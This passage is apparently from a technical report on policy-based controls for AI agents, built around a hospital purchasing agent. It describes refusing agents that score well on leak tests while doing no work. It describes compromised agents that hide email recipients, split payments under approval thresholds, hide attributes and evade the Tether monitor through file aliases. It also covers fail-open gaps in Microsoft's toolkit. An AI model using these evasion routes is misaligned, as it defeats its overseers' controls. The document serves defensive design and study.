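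Some denials should not be open to override. If the data protection office's denial reflects a legal duty, the hospital's managers cannot waive it. Any exception has to come from the law, and the office can write it into the policy before an emergency. A failed check should be treated differently from a denial. If the name check crashes, the approvers could let an employee do the check by reading the list, so that it is still carried out rather than overridden.

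#### How does it expire?

Ripple lists no expiry date among a policy's fields, so the override can remain in place permanently, although each use needs its own approvals. An institution could write a time limit into a condition, since conditions can read the current time.

The hospital could limit each override to one payment and one deadline, such as 18:00 on Friday. A single-use approval like EffectMatch's would stop the agent from paying again on Saturday. But the emergency approvers would have to sign again if the software crashed after claiming the approval but before sending the money, so someone should stay available until the bank confirms the payment.

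Frequent overrides are a sign that an ordinary policy is wrong. If staff lift the file-format rule every month, the platform operator should change it.

### Who may change the combining rule?

Anyone who can make the finance quorum's decision final can release the patient names without changing the data protection office's policy. The power to change the combining rule therefore needs at least as much protection as the power to make a payment.

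Ripple's documentation includes a policy, with a rank of 750, for requests to create or update policies. The proposer must have the role "policy-operator", and two people with that role must approve. The proposer counts as one of them, so only one other policy-operator needs to approve. EP-QUORUM is stricter because it bars people from approving their own proposals. If a program submits the request, Ripple does not count it as an approver, which is a sensible rule for AI agents too.

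The example has some gaps that a hospital should not copy:

- The policy also covers updates to itself, so two operators could reduce the quorum to one.
- The operators could add a policy with rank 751 that approves later changes automatically. In Ripple's format, leaving out the approval steps has this effect, whereas an empty list of steps rejects the request.
- Locking and unlocking policies are separate request types that the example does not cover. A broad fallback policy with weaker approval steps could govern them.

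Ripple's conditions can check a proposed policy's rank and approval steps. The hospital could use this to require a larger quorum for any proposal ranked 700 or above, and to reject one with no approval steps. Ties in rank are less of a concern because the older policy wins.

Anchorage Digital, another company that holds digital assets, separates the two powers more clearly. A vault's policy governs withdrawals, but changing that policy requires a quorum under an administrator policy or a vault-management policy. The people who approve withdrawals cannot lower their own threshold unless they also control that other policy. Changes to the administrator policy also need a quorum. Since levels cannot be added forever, some policy must eventually govern its own changes or depend on someone outside the system.

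Architecting Autonomy's *Layered Boundary Evolution* argues that the power to change authority must itself be limited. According to Architecting Autonomy's *The Autonomous Governor*, whoever changes the rules must be separate from what they change, and the system may not extend its own rules without a human command. At the hospital, the purchasing agent could report that a rule blocks many harmless payments and propose a correction, but could not adopt it.

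Separation alone does not protect the data protection office, because if both policy operators work for the platform operator, they can follow the procedure and still remove the office's veto. A change should therefore need consent from every domain whose veto it would weaken. Ripple's approval steps could implement this by requiring approval from two policy operators and someone from data protection.

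The disadvantage is that an office could refuse to give up a veto it no longer needs. In *Cross-Domain Governance*, the same problem arises between organisations: neither can amend a shared contract alone, so an outdated one may stay in force. Inside the hospital, if the offices have not agreed after a month, the board could make the decision.

No quorum can approve the first version of the rule, because no rule yet defines the quorum. Ripple's *Design your policies* advises institutions not to rely on later changes to make basic governance safe. If the hospital starts with one administrator who can change everything and plans to add a quorum later, that administrator can block the change or quietly create an exception first. The finance and data protection offices should therefore check and sign the initial configuration before the agent gets access to the payment tool.

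## What if a policy is missing, out of date or blind to earlier steps?

Deny-overrides can work as designed and still let the agent send patient names to a supplier. It combines only the decisions it receives, and those depend on what the request contains, when the policies ran and how much of the agent's earlier work they took into account.

### Denials that never apply

If the labelling service leaves out the label "patient data", a denial that depends on that label doesn't apply, so deny-overrides returns the platform operator's permit.

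Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, define the property that is missing here. They call a policy language safe if leaving facts out of a request can never turn a refusal into a permit. Let *q* ⊑ *q*′ mean that request *q*′ contains everything in *q* and possibly more, and rank decisions that grant access above those that don't. A language is safe if, for every policy *p*,

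*q* ⊑ *q*′ ⟹ *p*(*q*) ≤ *p*(*q*′)

A policy with two rules under first-applicable is enough to prove that a core part of XACML is not safe. The first rule denies doctors access to a log, and the second permits everybody. A request that lists the role "doctor" is refused, but the same request without the role is permitted. Requests must be true in any language, but in an unsafe one they must also be complete.

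Some logic-based policy languages are safe because they treat a missing fact as unknown instead of false. A rule that permits lists without patient names then applies only if the request states that the list contains no names. The drawback is that requests must state what is absent as well as what is present, and the policy may reach no decision. However, the decision point can start with the facts it has and fetch others only when the policy needs them.

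A fact can also be missing because somebody withheld it. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, call this an attribute-hiding attack. In their example, a company lets its employees open confidential files unless they also work for its direct competitor. Someone who works for both can open the files by hiding the second job. In a similar case from *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013), a rule bars Austrian members from a document, and an Austrian attacker corrupts the record of her nationality.

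PTaCL, the policy language that Crampton and Morisset propose, separates a condition that doesn't match from one whose attribute is missing. If the attribute is missing, it evaluates the policy both as if it applied and as if it didn't, and returns every decision that could result. The cautious way to use this set is to permit the action only if permit is the sole possibility. Applied to the hospital's labels, with the operator's permit and deny-overrides, this gives:

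| Labels in the request | Data protection office | Possible results | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice", "patient data" | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| None | Deny or not applicable | Deny or permit | Deny |
| "invoice" | Not applicable | Permit | Permit |

The last row could be a harmless list, or a list from which someone removed a single label. The two requests are identical, so no evaluation method can tell them apart. One remedy is for the labelling service to return either all of a document's labels or none, but the hospital may not control the service.

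Crampton and Morisset prove a result that doesn't need this assumption. It requires that removing values from a request can only make a policy's conditions harder to match, and that the combining operator lets "not applicable" block a permit. Any incomplete request that gets a permit would then also get one if it were complete. To use this result, the data protection office would replace its denial with a permit that depends on a positive fact, such as "name check passed". An attacker who hides that fact only loses the permit. The drawback is the same as under the strict conjunctive rule, since a "not applicable" result now blocks payments.

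### Gaps and errors in Microsoft's toolkit

In Microsoft's draft specification for the Agent Governance Toolkit, a condition that refers to a missing field must evaluate to false rather than cause an error. This applies to every comparison, including "not equal". Suppose the data protection office denies payments where "name_check" is not equal to "passed". If the field is missing, that condition is false, so the denial doesn't apply. It is safer to permit payments only where "name_check" equals "passed" and deny everything else by default.

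The toolkit skips the folder hierarchy if a request has no path, so a missing field can change which policies it uses. If the path points outside the root folder, the toolkit must return an empty set of policies. The draft doesn't specify what decision follows, but in the mode without folders, having no files means "allow". Microsoft warns that a compromised agent could alter these fields if the software that supplies them runs in the same process as the agent, and recommends signing the fields or evaluating policies outside that process.

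The toolkit can use two external, general-purpose policy engines that a hospital may already have, Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA), but it consults them only when no local rule matches. Suppose the data protection office keeps its policy in Cedar and the platform operator has a local rule that permits payments. The local rule matches, so Cedar never runs, even if its policy would deny the payment. The toolkit also doesn't combine the external engines' decisions with each other. It queries the engines in the order they were registered and follows the first result returned without an error.

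The table shows what happens to a payment that the data protection office would deny, if Cedar is the only external engine:

| State of the Cedar engine | A local rule permits | No local rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| It works | Allow | Deny |
| It returns an error | Allow | The default, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it |
| The call to it causes an unhandled exception | Allow | Deny |

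The last two rows come from different sections of the draft. The section on external engines requires the toolkit to skip an engine that returns an error. The section on failures requires a denial after any unhandled exception, including errors in communicating with external engines. The two are compatible only if a returned error doesn't count as an exception. In that case, whether the payment goes out during an outage depends on whether the connector was written to catch the timeout and return it as an error.

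Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026), a decision record dated 10 April, appears to rule this out. It requires a denial for errors such as a timeout in an external engine, and allows no setting that would let the action through. But the draft specification, dated five weeks later, still contains the rule about skipping engines.

The toolkit's next version partly resolves this by adopting the Agent Control Specification, under which runtime failures return a denial with a reserved reason code. In Microsoft's example, the configuration attaches an external policy directly to the point before a tool call, so the policy is no longer a fallback. The new version is still in public preview, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release.

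Policy authors still have to decide how a rule handles missing fields. One of Microsoft's published rules blocks access to the records of customers in sensitive risk tiers, such as "restricted". If a record has no tier, the rule treats it as "standard" and doesn't block access. This did no harm in Microsoft's test, where every system supplied the field. Changing the fallback value to "restricted" would make the rule safe for systems that may omit the field, but it would also block some ordinary records.

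Other software used with the toolkit can also weaken its safeguards. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a page about using the toolkit with the Strands agent-building framework, lists "throw", "proceed" and "deny" as ways to handle an error. "Proceed" presumably lets the action run, the option Microsoft's decision record excluded.

### Permits that go stale

Suppose all the hospital's offices permit the payment at noon, but it waits in a queue until 16:00. In the meantime, the data protection office might tighten its policy, the finance director might lose her right to approve payments, or the hospital might learn something new about the agent. After any of these changes, the noon decision is no longer a good reason to pay, even though it was correct when it was made.

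Evaluating the policies again at 16:00 helps only if the changes have arrived. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, describes how an instruction to revoke a permission or replace a policy may pass through an issuer, a broker and several enforcement points. Each enforcement point may apply the instruction, refuse it or fail to apply it. If the hospital's payment gateway did not receive the new policy, a second evaluation would give the same answer as before. The data protection office therefore needs each enforcement point to confirm that it has applied the update.

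#### Authority that depends on evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to reduce an agent's authority when the evidence for trusting it lapses. The organisation sets a ceiling, and the agent's current authority can be anywhere below it. Only evidence that is valid and applies to the present situation supports that authority.

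The difference matters when the hospital replaces the language model behind its purchasing agent. A test report from last month may be genuine and in date, but it describes the old model. The agent's limit could then fall from €50,000 to a level where every payment needs approval, and rise again once the new model passes the test. Authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a severe market disruption invalidates the assumptions under which a trading agent was tested.

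To catch decisions made before such a change, the system keeps a counter called the authority epoch. The counter goes up by one whenever the agent's authority changes, and each permit includes the counter's value when it was issued. Suppose a trading order gets its permit in epoch 41 and joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, it is rejected because its permit is from epoch 41. The order needs a complete new authorisation, even though nobody has edited a policy.

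The epoch doesn't cover every change. If the finance director loses her right to approve payments, the agent's own authority stays the same and so does the epoch. Shajari's design has a separate version number for the conditions behind a particular action, including approvals, but makes it optional. A hospital that implemented only the epoch could make a payment based on a revoked approval.

It would also have to decide how revocation affects earlier approvals. If the director has retired, her signature from that morning may still be valid. If the hospital removed her on suspicion of fraud, it should cancel any of her approvals that haven't yet led to a payment. EP-QUORUM's time window limits how far apart approvals can be, but it doesn't ensure that the reasons for them still hold.

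Even with both numbers, the payment could pass its final check just before the authority changes and reach the bank just after. To prevent this, the payment service must check the numbers and make the payment in one indivisible step, which the hospital can't add to a bank's system by itself. Shajari's evidence is also limited to scripted scenarios for one trading setup with a simulated broker, and he doesn't claim that the results apply to other fields.

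#### Approving what will actually happen

An approval can be up to date and still cover the wrong action. Suppose the agent tells the finance director that it wants to pay the dialysis contractor €40,000, but the tool call contains someone else's account number. If she reads the agent's description while her device signs a hash of the tool call, her valid signature approves a payment to an account she never saw.

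Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, say that an approval protects something only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. They compare this with European rules for remote payments, which link the authentication code to the amount and the recipient, so changing either invalidates the code.

In their reference system, a gateway outside the agent's reach stores the tool call and builds the approval request from it. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. The approver signs a hash of the action on a personal device, as under EP-QUORUM. After approval, the gateway runs the stored call once and ignores any later version from the agent.

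In one of Kodathala and colleagues' attacks, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. The agent's description lists only the boss, but the gateway's request lists both recipients because it comes from the call itself. All the language models used as approvers accepted the agent's description and refused the gateway's version. The study tested no human approvers, so the result doesn't show how often a busy finance director would notice the second address.

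The problem also occurs outside their test system. They examined ten software environments for running agents and could measure how approval works in eight. In four of those eight, something could change the action after approval. Their gateway prevents this, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending so many requests that a tired approver eventually accepts a bad one.

Binding the approval to the action also doesn't keep the approval up to date. If the contractor's bank account changes hands at 14:00, the payment at 16:00 still matches what the director signed. The gateway therefore has to both compare the hash and check that the conditions behind the approval still hold.

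### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

All the checks so far concern one action at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to email suppliers about their orders and to read the patient register to plan home deliveries. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but if the agent reads the register and then emails a supplier, it could send patient names outside the hospital.

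*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes such cases with policies on execution paths. A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has completed so far,

*P* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ᵢ)

where each step records the type of action, its input and its output. With *s*\* as the proposed next step and Σ as the facts shared across agents, the probability of a violation that a policy returns is

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ)

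Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent *A* and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, regardless of earlier steps.

One of the paper's example policies is meant to stop data from leaking. It gives each piece of data a sensitivity level. If the proposed step sends something outside, the policy divides the highest level the agent has read by the highest level on the scale. Otherwise, it returns 0. If the hospital uses a scale from 0 to 4, with purchase orders at 1 and the patient register at 4, the results are:

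| Step already taken | Proposed step | Access control | Path policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Email the supplier | 0 | 0.25 |
| Read the patient register | Email the supplier | 0 | 1 |
| Email the supplier | Read the patient register | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows contain the same steps in the opposite order, and only one order can leak the names. A policy that evaluates each step separately can't distinguish the two orders. It could ban one of the steps altogether, but then the agent couldn't do part of its job.

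The policy is still crude. A score of 1 means only that the agent has read patient data, so the policy would also stop an email that contains none, such as one that only confirms a delivery time. The 0.25 is a ratio of sensitivity levels, and nobody has shown that it matches the real probability of a violation. The paper lists calibrating such risks as an open problem.

#### Combining scores from several policies

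If several policies return scores π₁ to πₙ for the same step, the paper combines them as

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

A policy that returns 1 makes the combined score 1, so it can still veto an action as long as the hospital blocks every action with that score. Lower scores accumulate, so two scores of 0.25 give 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44, whereas taking the maximum would give 0.25.

This is useful if the two policies have found separate problems. But the formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the possible violations are independent, and it isn't idempotent. If two servers run the same policy and both return 0.25, the duplicate raises the score to 0.44 although it adds no information. The hospital should therefore remove duplicates before combining the scores.

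#### An approval somewhere on the path

The paper also has a policy that requires human approval before external actions by high-risk agents. It returns 1 if no approval appears on the path and 0 if one does. Taken literally, this means one approval covers every later external action in the same task. The finance director could approve an email about a delivery date, and the agent could then send the patient register without further approval.

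The same weakness appears in the paper's method for making path policies fast. The system keeps a short summary of the path so that it doesn't have to read the whole path at every step. The summary includes the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether an approval has occurred, but a yes-or-no entry for approval doesn't record what the person approved. The hospital could instead store the hash of the approved action and require it to match the hash of the proposed action.

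#### Payments split into small parts

A limit on single payments also doesn't account for earlier ones. The agent could pay the €40,000 invoice as five payments of €8,000, each below the finance office's €10,000 threshold. Kodathala and colleagues include this kind of splitting among their attacks on approval. A path policy can prevent it by applying the threshold to the total of the proposed payment and those already made on the same invoice.

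The total has to cover every agent that can pay. In an example from Microsoft (2026), three agents share a cap of 100 calls per minute and make 40, 35 and 30 calls. Together they reach 105, so the toolkit slows them down. A per-minute cap is better for preventing server overload than for catching split invoices, because an agent could wait a minute between payments. The finance office would need a running total for each invoice that never resets.

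#### History can go missing too

Path policies, which judge an action by the steps before it, need a record of those steps. Microsoft gives the example of an agent's access to the messaging service Slack, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The Agent Control Specification can take this into account, but its runtime keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software has to supply the history each time.

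If that software restarts and sends an empty history, the path policy finds no sensitive reading and returns 0. This is the same problem as the missing label. The hospital could number each step and refuse external actions whenever a number is missing. If one agent reads the register and another sends the email, the software also has to combine their histories, because neither history contains both steps.

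### The price of failing closed

Refusing the action is the usual answer to all these gaps, and it means that one unavailable domain can halt the agent. Suppose each of the hospital's four domains has a policy service that works 99% of the time, which amounts to about 88 hours of downtime a year. If their outages are independent and every payment needs all four, the agent can pay only

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961

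or about 96% of the time. It would be unable to pay for about 345 hours a year, or two weeks in total.

Microsoft accepts this drawback in its decision record. A faulty pattern or a misconfigured external engine will block legitimate actions until someone repairs it, but the blocked actions make the fault visible, whereas an error that lets actions through may go unnoticed. This argument is convincing when someone is watching, but less so when a payment to a supplier of dialysis filters is blocked on a Friday night and nobody is there to notice.

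An attacker can no longer get a forbidden payment through by crashing a policy service, but the crash stops all payments, which could still help someone who wants to disrupt the hospital. Morrison's rule on missing gates has the same drawback.

The hospital can reduce downtime without giving up the protection by adding a second server for each domain. This would cut the total to about three and a half hours a year if the two servers in each domain fail independently. They won't fail independently if both load the same faulty policy file.

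The hospital could also reuse stored decisions, but this brings back the problem of stale permits. How long a decision stays valid depends on what it covers. The data protection office's decision on a particular delivery list holds until the list or the policy changes, so the hospital could reuse it during a short outage. A decision that the contractor's account is in good standing could become wrong within minutes.

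Shajari's approach suggests reducing the agent's authority instead of removing it. While the name check is down, for example, the agent could still compare invoices with orders and prepare payments, but not send attachments. An employee could make urgent payments through the bank's own website. She would have to check the delivery list for patient names herself, because otherwise an outage would become a way around the data protection office's veto.

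## Can conflicts be found before the agent runs?

So far, the hospital has learned of each conflict from a payment that stopped or should have stopped. It could find many of them earlier, because a program can analyse the policies without running the agent. This static analysis turns the policies into logical conditions and covers every request those conditions can describe, whereas a test checks the decision on one example, such as the €40,000 invoice.

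It can answer four questions about the policies and, where the hospital uses a quorum, a fifth about its staff.

| Question | What the analysis looks for | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Do two policies ever disagree? | A request that one permits and the other denies | Finance permits a payment, but the attached list contains patient names |
| Can a rule never take effect? | A rule whose removal changes no decision | A permit for payments above €100,000, under a rule that denies everything above €60,000 |
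| Does some action have no applicable rule? | A request for which every policy returns not applicable | An order for office furniture |
| Can any action satisfy all domains? | A request that every domain permits | None, if one office permits payments only in the evening and another only during the day |
| Can the roster fill the quorum? | Enough different people who may approve | Two approvers needed, but one person holds two of the three posts |

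A disagreement is not always a mistake. Ramli (2015) points out in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* that a combining algorithm always returns a single decision, so the conflict never reaches the enforcement point. Finding the conflict still lets the offices check that the combining rule settles it the way they want. The second question also depends on the combining rule, because the permit for payments above €100,000 has no effect under deny-overrides but would take effect under permit-overrides.

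The roster needs its own check because staffing changes can make a correct policy file impossible to satisfy. If the head of accounts leaves and the treasurer covers both posts, the 2-of-3 rule still lists three roles, but only two people hold them. When the treasurer tells the agent to pay an invoice, she cannot approve it herself, which leaves only the finance director. A *k*-of-*n* list therefore needs at least *k* + 1 different people if any of them may propose a payment. Even that may not be enough if each place requires a particular role. Five people cannot fill one place for accounts and one for treasury if only one of them is qualified for either.

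### Finding a conflict by hand

Suppose the finance office permits payments of up to €10,000, and larger ones if the director has signed. The data protection office denies any payment with patient names attached, except to the home-delivery contractor. Four variables describe a payment:

- *a* is the amount in euros.
- *s* is true if the director has signed.
- *n* is true if the list contains patient names.
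- *h* is true if the recipient is the home-delivery contractor.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", finance permits a payment if (*a* ≤ 10,000) ∨ *s*, and data protection denies it if *n* ∧ ¬*h*. The two offices disagree whenever both conditions hold:

((*a* ≤ 10,000) ∨ *s*) ∧ *n* ∧ ¬*h*

The last two parts require a list with names and a recipient other than the contractor. The first part requires either a small amount or a signature. The signed €40,000 invoice is one solution. An unsigned order for €50 is another, and staff who worried only about large invoices might not have tested it.

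Finance could remove the conflict by permitting only lists without names, which adds ¬*n* to its condition. No payment could then satisfy the formula, because it would contain both *n* and ¬*n*. However, this would also withdraw finance's permit from the home-delivery contractor, whose lists must contain names. It is better to add (¬*n* ∨ *h*), which removes the conflict but keeps the exception. If the list has names, this part requires *h*, which contradicts the formula's ¬*h*.

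### Listing the possible requests

A hospital with hundreds of rules needs a program to do this search. Ramli uses answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds every set of facts that fits. The method has three steps:

1. It translates the parts of an XACML policy, including the combining algorithms, into logical rules.
2. It has the solver build requests by choosing one subject, one action, one resource and one environment value from a database.
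3. It rejects every request that does not show the fault, such as one on which no two rules disagree.

Any request that remains is a concrete example of the fault, called a witness. If none remains, no combination of the listed values produces the fault. Ramli uses the same method to find gaps, which are requests that no policy covers. An intruder could look for a gap and use it to get in if the enforcement point permits whatever the policies do not deny.

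The search covers only the values in the database, so it would miss a conflict at an amount nobody had listed. Ramli also leaves out indeterminate results, reasoning that errors occur only while a system is running, so the hospital would not learn what happens when the name check crashes. The paper reports no speed measurements, so it does not show how many policies the method can handle.

The test for unreachable rules has a more serious problem. Ramli calls a rule unreachable if it never affects the decision on any request, but the program as printed tests only one artificial request that contains all the listed values at once. At the hospital, that request would include both a clean list and a list with names. Under deny-overrides, the data protection office's denial would override the platform operator's permit, and the program would report the permit as safe to remove, even though it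 may decide every payment with a clean list. A safer test removes the rule and checks whether the decision changes for any request.

### Solving for the request

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can work with amounts directly, so nobody has to list every amount. They check formulas that combine logical conditions with arithmetic and other kinds of data. Given the hospital's conflict formula, the solver either finds values for the four variables that satisfy it or shows that none exist.

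Margheri and colleagues use this method for FACPL. They translate each policy into four formulas, which give the conditions for permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate, and prove that every request satisfies exactly one of them. A policy is complete if its "not applicable" formula has no solution. Two policies are disjoint if no request that one permits or denies is also permitted or denied by the other. This is stricter than having no conflict, because the finance office and the platform operator overlap on every payment they both permit, even though they agree on it. The completeness check counts indeterminate as an answer, so a complete policy can still return an error on some requests.

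In one electronic prescription service, pharmacists abroad may read a patient's prescriptions but not write them. The first version of the patient's policy contained only permits. The analysis showed that when a pharmacist tried to write a prescription, this version returned "not applicable" instead of denying the request. A second version added a default denial, and the analysis confirmed that it was complete and still permitted everything the first one did.

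The translation also records whether each attribute is missing or has the wrong type. This lets the solver start with an incomplete request and check how further facts could change the decision. The hospital could use this to find any label, such as "patient data", that a supplier could hide to turn a denial into a permit.

Some formulas are too hard for a solver, especially those that multiply unknown numbers or search through sets of values. Margheri and colleagues expect this to be rare in access control, but the hospital should still treat a conflict as possible when the solver gives no answer. Their proof also excludes policies that stop evaluating early, because nobody can predict where the evaluation will stop.

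### Cedar's analysis tools

Amazon's authorisation language, Cedar, allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that the company released in June 2025. The toolkit's compiler turns Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, and its command-line tool uses these formulas to analyse the policies.

Within one set of policies, the tool finds permits that another permit already covers, conditions that contradict themselves, permits that a prohibition always overrides, and types of action that the policies never allow. It can also compare an old set with a new one and report whether the new set is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each allows something the other denies).

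In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets owners see all their photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, and the last one forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, even though it looks the same. Owners can no longer see their own private photos. The hospital could make the same mistake by moving its ban on patient names into a separate rule and forgetting the home-delivery contractor.

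*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five analyses of this kind correct. They check whether a set of policies denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one set allows every request that another allows, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets have no allowed request in common. If an analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it reports is real. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof.

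The last of the five analyses can show when no action satisfies both of two offices. For three or more offices, comparing pairs is not enough. If one permits payments only on Monday and Tuesday, another only on Tuesday and Wednesday, and a third only on Monday and Wednesday, every pair shares a day, but no day is common to all three. The solver has to combine all the offices' conditions in one formula.

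Torlak's proofs assume that the solver is correct and that every record the policies refer to exists. They cover the Lean version, but AWS runs a Rust translation, which it tests against the Lean version every day with random inputs. In eight small example applications, with 2 to 15 policies each, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found redundant or overshadowed policies in three of the applications. The number of pairs to compare grows from 105 with 15 policies to 4,950 with 100, so a full comparison would probably take much longer for a large organisation.

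### Tether: proofs about a sequence of actions

Cedar's tools analyse one request at a time. *Tether* describes an engine for agents that run commands on a computer, where earlier steps can matter. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does and translates this into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The changes take effect only if the policy allows all the actions. If an agent copies a confidential file into a harmless report, Tether then treats the report as confidential and denies an upload that it would have allowed before the copy.

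Tether orders policies by permissiveness. One policy ranks at or below another if the second allows everything the first does, so a policy that denies everything is at the bottom and one that allows everything is at the top. A policy can use two operators to include others:

- "Require" means that the other policy must allow the action as well.
- "Grant" lets the other policy allow an action that none of the first policy's own rules covers.

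Suppose the purchasing department's policy requires the data protection office's policy, grants the platform operator's, and denies by default.

| Department's own rules | Data protection (required) | Platform operator (granted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None matches | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| None matches | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |

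Each included policy returns only allow or deny, so its own default decides if none of its rules matches.

A policy may refer only to policies that its author has already declared, so references cannot form a cycle and every evaluation ends. For example, if data protection's policy refers to finance's, finance's policy cannot refer back to it.

#### What Tether proves

Four of the proofs, also in Lean, hold for any policy written in the policy language. Adding a permissive rule to a policy cannot override a denial by one of its existing rules. Nothing can bypass a required policy. The order of the rules and included policies does not affect the decision. A denied action does not change the labels or privileges that Tether tracks.

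Because these properties do not show that a particular policy keeps secrets, Tether's developers also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. For example, secret data never leaves the local network, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights afterwards. Each proof shows that no allowed action can break the statement, so the statement holds for action sequences of any length. A language model helps write the proofs or looks for a counterexample, but the result is checked by Lean, which will not accept a mistake by the model as a proof.

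#### How it performed

The developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, and in some runs the agent also pursued a harmful goal.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
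| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes runs with background programs or database queries. By the paper's estimate, 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious. The developers also refined their policy by testing it on runs from these benchmarks, so it may do less well on other tasks.

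The proofs apply to abstract actions, so they protect a real file only if Tether has translated the command correctly. In another test, an AI agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, because the software that observes commands missed, for example, second names for the same file. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to 0% on the ten test tasks.

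### What a proof leaves out

A solver cannot use a rule written in ordinary language until someone translates it into a formal condition. The data protection office might tell staff in its handbook to send a supplier "no more than it needs". One person could translate this as a ban on names and another as a list of permitted fields. A proof would cover only the version used.

Attributes that a model supplies cause a similar problem. The hospital uses a classifier to set *n*, the variable from the hand-worked example. The analysis can therefore prove that no list marked as containing names leaves the hospital, but it can't prove that the classifier marks every list that contains names.

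Other organisations may also keep their policies secret. A bank, for example, has good reason to hide its fraud rules from fraudsters. The hospital can still treat the bank's decision as unknown, either permit or deny. If both must permit a payment, a proof that no names leave the hospital remains valid, because the bank can only block more payments. But the hospital cannot prove that a payment to the dialysis contractor will ever go through.

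Cedar's tools consider all data that fits the declared format, so adding a supplier to the register does not invalidate their results. Editing a policy does invalidate them, so the hospital should repeat the analysis before each edit takes effect. A roster check can become wrong as soon as an officer resigns, and a payment that has waited in a queue still needs its final check.

Errors are hardest to find when the formal policy differs from what its author wanted. Suppose a hospital's data protection office wants to prevent outsiders from identifying patients, but its rule mentions only names. A solver can prove that no names leave the hospital while the agent sends out a list of patient numbers. If the office copies the rule's wording into the statement to be proved, the proof repeats the mistake, so someone who did not write the rule could write that statement instead. The office could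 also read through solver-generated examples of actions the policies permit, since a list of patient numbers would stand out.

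## What have tests with AI agents shown?

Suppose the hospital tests its purchasing agent on 100 payments with patient names attached, and the agent sends none of them. The controls may be working, or the agent may be refusing every payment. The test can't distinguish these cases because it includes no payment that the agent should make.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, avoid this problem by testing in pairs. Each pair combines a forbidden use of some information with an authorised use that the task requires. *D* is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. *A* is 1 if the agent completes the authorised use and 0 if it doesn't. The score for the pair is

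*C* = (1 − *D*)*A*

| Agent | *D* | *A* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permits everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops only the forbidden use | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A refuse-everything agent has a violation rate of zero, which looks perfect until the score also counts the work it failed to do.

One experiment used 32 scenarios, each containing two values of the same type. The agent had to send one and withhold the other, while another model tried to get the forbidden value released. It ran 576 trials of each review method for each of two kinds of attack, so most cells in the table have two figures.

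| What the review used | Forbidden value withheld | Both outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| The type of content | 88.5% and 87.8% | 0% |
| Each value's own permission | 97.2% and 97.9% | 96.5% and 97.0% |
| The same, plus a program that deletes the forbidden value | 100% | 99.5% and 99.7% |

Reviewing by type stopped most leaks but never also let the authorised value through, because both values looked equally sensitive. The hospital's data protection office would make the same mistake if it blocked every list with patient names, including the ones the home-delivery contractor needs.

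The scenarios were artificial, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the count of leaks covers only exact copies of the forbidden value.

### Does a higher threshold change what an agent does?

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied how many signers a valid authorisation needs. In a typical task, an agent sees a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task has two versions with the same claim, which is true in one and false in the other, and the agent cannot see which it has.

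They call the smallest number of signers who can produce a valid authorisation the "authority cut". If 𝒬 is the collection of all groups of signers that the policy accepts, the cut is

κ = min |*Q*|, over every group *Q* in 𝒬

The smallest number of signers who can authorise a claim is 1 if any single signer is enough, and 2 if two particular signers must both agree or if any 2 of 3 must agree. An attacker who controls fewer signers than this cannot get a valid authorisation for a false claim if the signers keep separate keys and the honest ones never sign false claims.

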